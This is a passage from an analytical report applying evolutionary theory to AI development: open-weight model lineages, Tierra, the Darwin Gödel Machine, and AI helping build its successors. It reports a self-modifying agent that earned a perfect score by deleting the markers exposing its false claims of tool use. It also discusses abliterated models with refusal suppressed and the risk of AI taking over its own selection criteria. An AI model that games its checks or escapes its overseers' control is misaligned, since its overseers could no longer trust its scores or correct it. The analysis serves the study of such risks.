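| Arthur | Combinations of components | The components | Whether a combination meets a need | New designs reuse parts of several older ones |

Whether Campbell's theory holds depends on what "blind" means. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings. Variation is random if all variants are equally likely. It is undirected, the sense biologists use, if a variant's usefulness doesn't make it more likely to appear. It is unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether the variant will work. RoPE was neither random nor undirected, because Su's team derived it from the property they wanted. It was unjustified, because they had to train models to find out whether it helped. But nearly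 all research is unjustified in this sense, and hardly anyone would dispute Campbell's theory if that is all "blind" means.

Engineers cannot always predict what will work. In 2020 Shazeer tried several replacements for another part of the transformer, and one of them is now common. Shazeer credited their success to "divine benevolence" and offered no other explanation.

Ziman's account fits better because he thought a realistic model must include design as well as selection. He described selection at three stages, and RoPE went through all of them. Researchers judged the paper, companies decided whether to use the method in their models, and customers chose among the finished products. The companies can't have learned much about RoPE from the last stage, because customers don't choose a chatbot for its position encoding.

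The continuity that Basalla describes is easy to find in transformer language models. In 2019 OpenAI made a small change in GPT-2, moving a step called normalisation from the output of each layer to its input, as *Hierarchical Shift Mixing* (2026) describes. Even the transformer had a clear ancestor. Translation networks had used attention alongside recurrence since 2014, and the 2017 paper removed the recurrence. According to the book review *books* (2012), Basalla and Arthur both reject the heroic theory of invention, and this record supports them. But almost any invention has some ancestor, so Basalla's prediction is hard to disprove.

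The evidence for Nelson and Winter's theory is mixed. DeepSeek compressed what attention has to store, then added a way to skip most of it, and has kept refining that approach. MiniMax, another Chinese company, switched from a hybrid design to full attention and then to a different hybrid in about a year and a half. Neither case is a proper test, because a routine is a way of working, such as how a company decides which experiments to run, and a list of designs reveals little about that. Employees also take routines with them when they leave, and all eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023. A blog post, *The evolution of cornets*, discusses treating firms as species and similarly notes that pieces of their business plans pass sideways from one firm to another.

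Anderson and Tushman's theory is the most specific. They studied the cement, glass and minicomputer industries over periods of 24 to 92 years, and found that a breakthrough usually led to a single standard when patents were not a significant factor, but that the standard was never the original breakthrough design. The transformer fits both findings, because the industry settled on a decoder-only version of the 2017 design. Mixture of experts, now used in nearly all the leading open-weight models, looks like a standard too.

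But Anderson and Tushman also expected fewer new designs once a standard had emerged, and the variety of attention designs has grown. It may be that the overall design has settled while this one component is still in ferment. But that reading makes the theory harder to test, because one can nearly always find some level at which a technology has settled. Dosi's theory has the same difficulty. The return of recurrence is a break with the paradigm if the paradigm is attention, but ordinary progress if the paradigm is predicting the next token with a large network.

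Arthur's theory that new technologies combine existing ones fits the recent record best. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which combines the company's own recurrent layers with a form of DeepSeek's compressed attention. A month later Zhipu, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 34 layers of Moonshot's recurrent type and 11 that use a type of sparse attention DeepSeek developed. The theory explains less about RoPE, whose main novelty was mathematical.

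### Cornets that did not fit a tree

If designers borrow this freely, a family tree misrepresents descent. *Cornets* (2013), a blog post on evolutionary networks, describes how the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge ran into this problem with the cornets he collects, which are small relatives of the trumpet. He first drew a tree of 36 cornets from 17 features of their construction. The tree was bushy, with bursts of new models and the same features on many branches.

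Around 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the cornet's bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player a better grip. British makers adopted the change almost at once. Makers then added it to cheaper cornets that still had an older kind of valve, so a new feature moved back into an old line. A popular Victorian shape almost disappeared around 1900 and is now in fashion again. Recurrence has made a similar return in language models.

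In 2007 Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead. They built two ordinary trees and a network from the same data, added the network's cross-links to one of the trees, and removed any link that no feature in the shortest trees supported. The final network showed borrowing between lines as well as branching within them. The blog's author doubted that anyone else could repeat the procedure. A single shared feature is weak support for a link, because two makers can invent the same thing independently. Borrowing may also matter less for some artefacts. The same paper showed the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument, as a tree, though a later analysis that Tëmkin co-wrote showed it as a network.

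A simple test shows the same problem in language models. Take two features that a design either has or lacks. If each arose once, nobody dropped it and nobody borrowed it, at most three of the four possible combinations can exist. Leading open-weight models have all four:

| | Without DeepSeek's types of attention | With one of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without recurrent layers | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.3 |
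| With recurrent layers | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K3 |

A tree can produce this table only if a trait was lost, reinvented or borrowed from another branch. Here it was borrowed, since the companies had published their methods.

Gray, Greenhill and Ross argue that researchers can use phylogenetic methods to study cultural descent without first finding a cultural equivalent of the gene. They also concede that cultural evolution is often far from tree-like. The evolution of language models seems to be an extreme case of this.

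### Whether designed things can evolve

Borrowing complicates the evolutionary view, but other objections are more fundamental. Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, points out that artefacts do not reproduce, because people make each new one. The British philosopher Tim Lewens has pressed this objection. As MacIntyre (2015) puts it, evolutionary theories of technology lack a robust account of how artefacts reproduce, and without one it is unclear whether one artefact transmits anything to the next.

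Reproduction matters because selection improves a population step by step only if its better members are also more likely to produce still better ones. Wouters singles out this insight in a review of Lewens's book *Organisms and Artifacts* (2004). Suppose a drug company makes and tests millions of random molecules. It may find an excellent drug, but it has only sorted the molecules. This becomes selection in Lewens's sense only if the company uses the winner as the starting point for the next round. The same is true of an AI developer's choice of checkpoint.

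Evolutionary economists answer that something other than the artefact reproduces. In Nelson and Winter's theory, a firm that opens a second factory tries to copy the routines of the first. In Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen's account, routines are copied, and the firms that use them succeed or fail in the market. This reply works better for language models than for cornets, because much of a model's recipe is code, which another team can copy exactly if it can get access to it.

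The remaining objection is that designers, unlike natural selection, foresee results. Brey makes the same point as Godfrey-Smith, that choice plays a part in natural selection too. Brey also compares a designer to a breeder who wants certain traits but only partly controls the result. Designers have much more influence over which variants appear than over which ones succeed.

Brey also suggests that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions. RoPE rotates its queries because Su's team wanted a measure of relative distance, and appealing to selection does not improve that explanation. But the team's intentions do not explain why most companies chose RoPE over ALiBi, a method from the same year that lowers the match score between distant tokens. Explaining that choice requires knowing how the methods performed in many companies' models and what each company was looking for.

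### Competition in aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that competition between companies need not favour dangerous products if people do the selecting. Hendrycks, whom they are answering, expects competition to favour deceptive and power-seeking AI. Both sides accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks's conclusions about selfishness follow only from blind selection. They add that borrowing across lineages and large planned leaps make AI a marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

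Their historical evidence comes from two dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Flying has become much safer even though airlines and aircraft makers compete hard. Boudry and Friederich credit better physics and engineering, regulation, and passengers who avoid unsafe airlines. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. The estimated chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core has fallen over the decades, although critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Nuclear power causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents.

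These cases refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they do not show what usually happens. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades after doctors warned against it. Nuclear power is also a weak example of competition, since state companies and regulated monopolies built many of the reactors. Even in aviation, Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a rival Airbus model, and two crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded it, which suggests that they select for safety more than passengers do, who mostly compare prices and times.

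Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two ways in which AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft. A reactor has a few well-understood ways to fail, whereas a general-purpose AI can cause harm in very many. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft far better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that neither difference makes selection blind. That is true, but a regulator may know what to select for and still be unable to measure it. AI also differs in who gets hurt. Passengers die in an unsafe aircraft, so they and the airline both want a safe one. Someone who uses an AI model to write malware, or a company that profits from a reckless agent, may bear little of the harm.

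### Weights, recipes, firms or ideas

Among the theories that Brey discusses, the closest match is that of the economic historian Joel Mokyr, for whom the things that evolve are techniques, or sets of instructions. Most of the changes to transformer language models since 2017 passed between companies as parts of recipes, such as a formula for rotating queries or a router for experts. Whole recipes rarely spread, because companies keep their data and much of their code to themselves. The parts that spread are more specific than ideas. OpenAI's rivals had the idea of o1 as soon as they saw it, but they still had to work out a method. Companies choose and combine the parts, and MiniMax's changes of direction suggest that companies' designs are not very stable.

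Weights also play a part in this record, though a smaller one. YaRN extends an existing model, and DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model it had already trained. Tan and colleagues also describe ways to turn a trained transformer into a hybrid. In one, engineers replace all the attention layers with a cheaper kind, then restore them one at a time to see which ones matter most to the model. Weights can therefore be carried over into a new design, but they pass to another company only if their owner publishes, sells or loses them.

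This matters for Hendrycks's argument because that argument is about how models behave. A company that takes RoPE from a paper gets a way to mark token positions, but none of the behavioral traits of the models that used it before. A tendency to flatter or deceive could spread through weights, training data or the rewards that produced it, but not through a position encoding.

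## Open-weight models: reproduction in many hands

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the breeder's control over reproduction. Anyone can download the weights, change them and publish the result under a new name. The company can't retire the model as Anthropic retired Opus 3, and it can't count the copies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) notes that a business may download a model once, run it on its own computers and never appear in the download statistics again.

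Most of the visible copying happens on the website of Hugging Face, an American company that lets people share models. It hosted 2.96 million public models by August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's half-year report. Besides fine-tuning these models, people modify them in three main ways:

- Quantising stores each weight with fewer digits, so that the model fits on a cheaper computer.
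- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works alongside the unchanged original.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so the child has more than one parent.

### Two million models and their parents

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public details of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a modified model can name the one they started from, and the site stores the name as a tag. The researchers followed these tags from child to parent to rebuild the family trees. The method misses any parent that the uploader didn't name, and it treats different sizes of the same release as unrelated founders.

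One of the smaller trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, 5 of them fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. The other 128 descended from two of the fine-tunes. Quantised copies and adapters also rarely have offspring elsewhere on the site.

The researchers also counted chains of fine-tunes, which show how many fine-tunes have a longer recorded ancestry. They left out merges, so each fine-tune in the count has at most one parent.

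| Recorded ancestry | Fine-tunes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least a parent | 191,072 | 100% |
| At least a grandparent | 40,922 | 21% |
| At least a great-grandparent | 10,965 | 6% |

Nearly four in five fine-tunes start from a model with no recorded parent. Some family trees are nearly 40 generations deep, but a single developer could produce a chain that long by uploading every stage of a project.

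### Siblings that resemble each other more than their parent

To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' tags, which list details such as licence, languages, task and software. They treat this text as the models' DNA. Members of the same family had much more similar tags than random pairs did. But two fine-tunes of the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which we wouldn't expect if each child copied its parent with a few random errors.

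A simple calculation shows what the result requires. Suppose a fraction m of children change a given trait, each independently of the others. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m. If every child that changes switches to the same new value, two siblings match with probability

(1 − m)² + m²

This is larger than 1 − m only if m is more than one half. Licences changed in 15% of cases and tasks in 23%, so at those average rates neither trait could make siblings more alike than parent and child. The result probably comes from tags that most children in a family change in the same way, such as those that fine-tuning software adds automatically. Very large families also dominate the sample, because a model with 500 children supplies 124,750 sibling pairs and a model with two children supplies one.

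Tags are also a poor substitute for DNA because the weights, not the tags, determine how a model behaves. Measured by weights, siblings may well be less alike than parent and child, the reverse of the pattern in tags, since each fine-tune moves away from the same starting point in its own direction.

### Which way the traits drift

When a child's traits did differ from its parent's, the change usually went the same way.

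| Trait | Usual direction | Size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | From restrictive company licences to open ones | 15% of children differ from the parent; 84% of the changes fit a single ordering |
| Language | From many languages to a few, or to English alone | Over 75% of the models that list a language list English |
| Documentation | Shorter and more standardised | The child's description is about half as long; about 30% of derivatives' descriptions mention automatic generation |
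| Task | From general text processing towards generation, then classification | 23% of children differ from the parent |

The licence result surprised the researchers, because changing a model's licence can break the terms of the original. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement, and it forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. Models descended from Gemma most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which contain no such provisions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Uploaders may also carelessly choose the most familiar licence.

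The other drifts also reflect how uploaders document models more than how the models themselves change. A fine-tune whose uploader lists only English may still work in most of its parent's languages. Descriptions get shorter partly because software writes them.

Laufer and colleagues attribute the drifts to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. But a difference between parents and children is not yet selection, which requires some models to leave more descendants than others. An equation that the American scientist George Price published in 1970 separates the two:

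Change in the average = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's trait, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average number of offspring, and Δz is the offspring's average trait minus the parent's. Cov is the covariance and E is the average over all parents. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of offspring differing from their parents.

Suppose half of the parent models have an open licence and all parents have the same number of children. If 15% of the children of restrictively licensed models switch to an open licence, the open share rises from 50% to 57.5%. The first term is zero because no model has out-reproduced another. The drifts that Laufer and colleagues measured belong to the second term. Finding the first would require comparing the traits of models that have many children with those of models that have few.

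### The Qwen family

Model families clearly differ in how much they reproduce. Lambert and Brand counted the new derivatives made each month from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, and from its rivals. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share of Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. These figures leave out most quantised copies and all models with five or fewer downloads.

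Counts of Qwen's descendants vary by source. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, puts the total at 151,448, 4.7 times as many as Llama has, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 descendants of its 460 or so open models, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Alibaba probably uses a broader definition.

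Outsiders made all but 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, The AI Wire reports. The Qwen team made the rest. Other developers wanted to give the models new abilities. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen models on answers generated by its own R1 model, to teach them to reason step by step, and published the results for others to build on.

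Some of the most copied branches barely differ from the original. In Hugging Face's August ranking, Unsloth was the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. It is a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other developers' models, many of them Qwen. Quantised copies usually leave few offspring, but Unsloth's are an exception. People choose them largely because they are easy to use, so their popularity is weak evidence about which models behave better.

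Alibaba still makes each new generation of Qwen itself. It released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, Qwen 3 in April 2025 and Qwen 3.5 in February 2026, and each time developers began fine-tuning the new models. Most changes by outsiders have little chance to accumulate, because the next developer usually starts again from Alibaba's version. These developers resemble modern farmers who buy fresh hybrid seed from a company every year. Early wheat farmers resowed their own grain, so small changes could build up over centuries.

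### Many breeders or an ecosystem

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think open weights undermine the comparison with domestication. In passages that Boudry quotes, they argue that the comparison assumes central control over copying and variation. When copying is easy and many users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that selection happens at several stages. A company may choose docile models, but platforms that use them may then favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters, and attackers may favour models that are good at attacking.

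Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crop varieties and dog breeds came from thousands of people choosing independently, often without a plan. Someone who adapts a model for cyberattacks is a breeder with bad intentions, and the harm comes from those intentions, not from blind selection. Boudry also thinks that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one type, such as a selfish one.

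Müller and colleagues are right that later users undo companies' choices. Hobbyists publish "abliterated" versions of Qwen and other models, in which they have suppressed the internal signal that leads a model to refuse harmful requests. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China, which shows that undoing a developer's choice isn't always harmful. In both cases people changed the model to get a result they wanted, so by the definitions used here this isn't blind selection. Most of it is further training rather than selection of any kind.

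So Boudry is right about what to call the process, but having a breeder doesn't make an abliterated model any safer. Dangerous models also don't need to become common to do harm, since an attacker needs only one. Medieval farmers had less to fear from a neighbour's bad choices, because a bad variety of rye mostly harmed the people who grew it.

The evidence for Boudry's argument about diversity is mixed. Developers adapt Qwen for many purposes, much as people bred dogs to hunt, herd or guard, but they increasingly start from the same ancestor. If a version of Qwen has an unnoticed fault, thousands of derivatives may inherit it, whatever their makers wanted. Many people choosing independently have also pushed licences, languages and documentation in the same direction, although model tags can't show whether the models' behaviour is converging too.

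According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads, so the number of models can exaggerate how many developers have much influence. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. Müller and colleagues propose controlling replication and treating model variants as genetic material. Hugging Face could support this by removing a dangerous model, which would slow its spread, but copies would remain on other sites and private computers.

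### How to tell the two apart

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) objects that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds. For open-weight models, it would be useful to measure whether a model's number of descendants depends on what people value in it. If developers build on models because they are accurate, cheap to run or free of refusals, they are acting as breeders, however many of them there are. If a model spreads mainly because it is already the default in popular software, people's opinion of it explains much less of its spread.

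Download counts can't settle this. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and Lambert and Brand warn that automated programs repeatedly download the same files, especially those of small models. Someone once chose each of those models, but many of today's downloads may involve no new choice. Hugging Face could learn more by randomly varying which of several similar models its tutorials use as the example, then counting each model's derivatives a year later. A large effect would mean that position matters, and researchers could then check whether better models still overcome a bad position.

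AI agents complicate the test because they now search Hugging Face for models and train new ones there. Hugging Face says they have made tens of millions of requests. When a person asks an agent to find a good model for reading invoices, the person has set the purpose, but the agent may pick the parent model. Hugging Face publishes each agent program's share of this traffic but not how many models agents chose or made, so outsiders can't tell how often agents pick the parent.

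Testing whether later users undo companies' choices requires a different measurement. Researchers could send the same harmful requests to a large sample of parent models and their derivatives, and weight the answers by how many descendants each model has. If compliance rises from one generation to the next, users are steadily reversing what the companies selected for. If the rise is confined to a few branches, abliterated models are more like a specialised dog breed than a change in the whole population.

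The clearest sign of an ecosystem would be a line of models that kept spreading after people stopped wanting it, as barnyard grass does in a rice paddy. Existing figures suggest instead that a model nobody chooses stays on the server and leaves no offspring. Hugging Face reports that users' engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and according to The AI Wire, about 86% of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads by August 2026.

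## Selection run by software: Tierra, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AI that builds AI

An agent that searches Hugging Face for a model to build on still pursues a goal that a person gave it. Researchers have also built systems in which software does most of the breeding. In Tierra, created by the American ecologist Thomas Ray, small programs copied themselves and competed for space in a computer's memory, and nobody set a goal for them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent repeatedly rewrites its own code, and coding tests help to determine which versions it builds on. Companies such as Google now use AI models to write code and generate training data for the models that will replace them.

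| | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | AI companies in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of new variants | Random errors | The agents themselves, advised by another model | Researchers and AI models |
| What decides which variants reproduce | Competition for memory and processor time | A formula that favours high scores | Researchers and managers, partly relying on AI graders |
| Who set the criterion | Nobody | The researchers, by choosing the tests | The company |
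| What offspring inherit | The program | The agent's code, with the same model weights | Recipes, data and sometimes weights |

### Parasites in a computer's memory

Ray described Tierra in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He wrote the first program by hand, in 80 instructions. It only measured its own length, reserved a free stretch of memory and copied itself there. The copy then ran as a separate program. Occasionally, an instruction changed at random. All the programs took turns on the processor, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted the oldest ones, but it deleted programs sooner if they made many errors.

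Each program used short patterns of instructions as markers. To start its copying routine, it searched for the nearest matching marker, which could be in its own code or a neighbour's. Programs could run their neighbours' code but not overwrite it. Parasites arose from these rules in four steps:

1. An error changed the marker at the start of one program's copying routine, so that it looked like the marker for the end of the program.
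2. When the program measured itself, it stopped there and got a length of 45 instructions instead of 80.
3. It copied only those 45 instructions, so its offspring had no copying routine.
4. The offspring searched for a copying routine, found a neighbour's and used it to copy themselves.

A parasite had less to copy, so it could reproduce faster than its host when both got equal time on the processor. But it could not reproduce without hosts nearby, so parasites declined when hosts became rare. Resistant hosts evolved, and then hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine redirected the parasite's processor to copy the hyper-parasite instead. One later program could copy itself unaided with only 22 instructions.

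Ray's rules influenced the outcome, since equal turns on the processor favour short programs. But selection was blind because he did not choose which programs reproduced, just as farmers who sowed barley densely did not choose which seedlings would shade the others. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use Tierra as an example of an ecosystem scenario.

Tierra also supports their claim that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reaches human intelligence, because a program of 45 instructions could exploit another. It is weaker evidence that blind selection would make AI more capable, since Ray's programs mostly evolved to be shorter. They also posed no danger to other computers, because they ran on a simulated computer with its own instruction set and could not have worked anywhere else.

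### An agent that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that a change would be an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead of proofs in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

Their agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which includes the model's instructions, its tools and the order in which it works. The agent can change this code but not the model's weights. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

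1. It drew a parent at random from an archive of agents, giving some a better chance than others.
2. A separate OpenAI model, o1, read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent made that change to its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child tried 10 coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it tried 50 more, and the strongest agents tried another 140. (These numbers are for SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix.)
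5. Every child that ran and could still edit code joined the archive, even if its score was poor. The system discarded the rest.

About half of the children passed the last step. A breeder who worked this way would keep every healthy animal but mate the best ones more often. An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already had. An agent that solved half the tasks and had no children had a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solved a fifth. After nine working children, its weight fell to 0.05, roughly level with the weaker agent. Livestock breeders limit the use of a prize ram for a similar reason, to keep other families in the flock.

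The researchers compared the full system with three simpler ones. The table shows the best agent's score on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
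| Always uses the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive evidently helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a breeder who kept only the top scorer would have lost that line. Self-improvement seems to have helped too, since children did better when improved agents wrote the changes. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably too large to be due to chance.

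But part of the best agent's gain on Polyglot was luck, as it can be for the best of many variants on Chatbot Arena. The system had selected agents on only 50 of the tasks. On the whole benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% instead of 38.0%, while the first agent scored about the same as before, so the improvement shrank from 24 points to 16.5.

The changes were ordinary software engineering, such as viewing part of a file or making several attempts and picking the best. In this report's terms, they altered the recipe for using a model and left the model itself the same. Some of the changes also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the best SWE-bench agent, compared with 19.0% in the first agent. On Polyglot, the evolved code raised the scores of two other models by only about one point, though Zhang and colleagues count that transfer as a success too.

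### Whether the machine is still being bred

Müller and colleagues think techniques like this are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. They emphasise that the search is open-ended and improves the system's ability to change itself. Boudry replies that people set the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He quotes a comparison Claude suggested to him, which likens the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

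Boudry is right about Zhang and colleagues' system. The agents could not change the formula for choosing parents or the rule for the archive. People also guided the variation by instructing o1 to propose general improvements rather than fixes for a single task. Only the removal of broken agents resembles what happened in Tierra, since an agent that cannot edit code could not produce a child anyway.

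Some other systems give software more control. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Dairy breeders similarly judge a bull by the milk his daughters produce.

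These changes make the search more powerful but keep the human criterion. Zhang and colleagues' suggestion to let the tasks evolve along with the agents would come closer to removing it, because improvement would no longer depend on a single fixed objective. If nobody checked which tasks survived, the criterion could drift away from anything a person wanted. Müller and colleagues' warning therefore applies better to this proposal than to the machine they were discussing.

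### How much AI contributes to its successors

In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a new model's safety report, which includes figures on the laboratory's own use of AI. The share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work or more rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If both figures describe the same changes, at least 79% of them were mostly AI's work and also needed human help. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

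In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was a major factor in the recent gains and in the release of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models help researchers to design networks, tune settings, generate training data and debug successors. Kavukcuoglu said Google would keep human oversight, and did not claim that the process runs without people.

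AI could speed up testing and release without improving each model much, and four releases are not necessarily four generations, as with Claude. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much it improves the models, because writing code is only part of developing them. To measure AI's effect, Google would have to develop similar models with and without AI's help, using the same computing power.

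### Delegating the measurement, the choice or the criterion

A breeder can delegate part of the work and still be the breeder. Dairy farmers use software that ranks bulls and suggests matings, but people decide how much weight to give to milk, health and fertility. With AI, it helps to ask separately who measures the candidates, who chooses among them and who decides what counts as better.

In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares answers against principles that people wrote, and its judgements replace many human ratings. This delegates the measurement, as a poultry breeder might by hiring someone to count eggs. But a grader from the same line as the candidates may share their faults and fail to notice them. The candidates may also interfere with the measurement. Lo and Zhao describe an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine that tried to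 stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they had not. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed such false claims.

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks its own parents using a formula that people set. A company delegates more of the selection when it lets an agent decide which experiments get computing time, because untested ideas cannot contribute to a successor. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop future Gemini models. It matters a great deal how large that part is and whether researchers review the experiments the agents reject.

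When a farmer puts cocks and hens in one yard and lets the hens choose their mates, the hens' preferences shape the next generation, within the limits of the yard, and the farmer no longer decides what it should be like. An AI company would lose control of selection in the same way if its models decided what counted as a better model and nobody could overrule them. The company might still own the computers and approve each release, but its approval would mean little if people could not judge what they were approving. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successors delays delegation but does not limit what is delegated.

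Lo and Zhao's model helps show which of the three matters most. They use "Darwinian" for selection alone, "Lamarckian" for selection with inherited learning, and "agent-directed" for the version that adds a search among variants.

The speed of selection alone depends on how many individuals already have the right behaviour. In the example where it took about 145 generations, every tenfold drop in their starting number adds about 28 more. If there are none, selection cannot produce the behaviour, because the model does not include mutation. Learning and search do not need any such individuals at the start, and in the long run they determine the speed of change almost entirely. More search has diminishing returns, and using ten variants per generation instead of one cut the time only from about 6 generations to 4.

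In this model, "agent-directed" means only that the agent makes the variants and decides how many to try. An external evaluator identifies the best one, and the target also comes from outside. If people set the target, they are still breeding, but they have delegated the search to the agent.

A mistake in the target can last a long time. In the model, individuals choose between two actions, and the best strategy is to choose the first 60% of the time. Suppose the evaluator's target is 55%. The searching individuals will be close to it within about six generations and will look almost perfect to the evaluator. Those who behave correctly will still reproduce faster, but their advantage in growth per generation will be only

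0.6 × ln(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.005

or about half a percent. If they start as one individual in 10,000, they will need roughly 2,200 generations to make up 90% of the population. An AI company can correct its criterion much sooner, but only if someone compares the models with what people wanted and not just with the evaluator's scores.

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection need not become blind if AI also takes over the criterion for selection. An AI that understood its own situation could plan its development, deciding which features to add, keep or remove, and they see no reason to expect its choices to be blinder than a human breeder's. That seems right for a single system with foresight. But selection with a purpose can still be dangerous, as they acknowledge in the case of military AI that people breed to be lethal.

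Their argument is less convincing if many systems design their own successors. Suppose some of them prefer successors that make many copies of themselves, while others prefer successors that make few. The first kind will become more common, and so will its preference, even if nobody wanted that result. Each system would still choose its successor's design deliberately, but the criteria for those choices would be under blind selection.

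Companies do not yet work this way, since people still approve the models they release. But a company that uses AI graders could check whether its criterion is drifting by having each new grader rank the same set of old answers and comparing the rankings with those of a human panel. If the graders' rankings diverged further from the panel's with each generation, the company would be losing control of the criterion, even if every new model scored higher than the last.

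## Feral animals and weeds: what happens when people stop choosing

When people stop breeding a population, it keeps evolving, but survival and mating outside human control now determine which members reproduce. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence from animals and plants and concluded that going feral is not simply domestication in reverse, despite the common belief that feral populations turn back into their wild ancestors. Rice and the chickens of the Hawaiian island of Kauai are two of the best-studied cases.

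### Rice that sows itself again

Weedy rice is the same species as cultivated rice. It grows in paddies around the world, competes with the crop and drops its grain before farmers can harvest it. *Diverse genetic mechanisms underlie worldwide convergent rice feralization* (Qiu, Jia and colleagues, 2020) compared the genomes of 524 weedy plants from 16 countries with those of cultivated and wild rice, and found that the weeds had evolved from cultivated rice many times. Some lines split from the crop roughly 2,000 years ago and others very recently. Of 75 weeds from three provinces in southern China, 27 probably descend from Nanjing 11, a variety that farmers grew widely from about 1980 to 2005.

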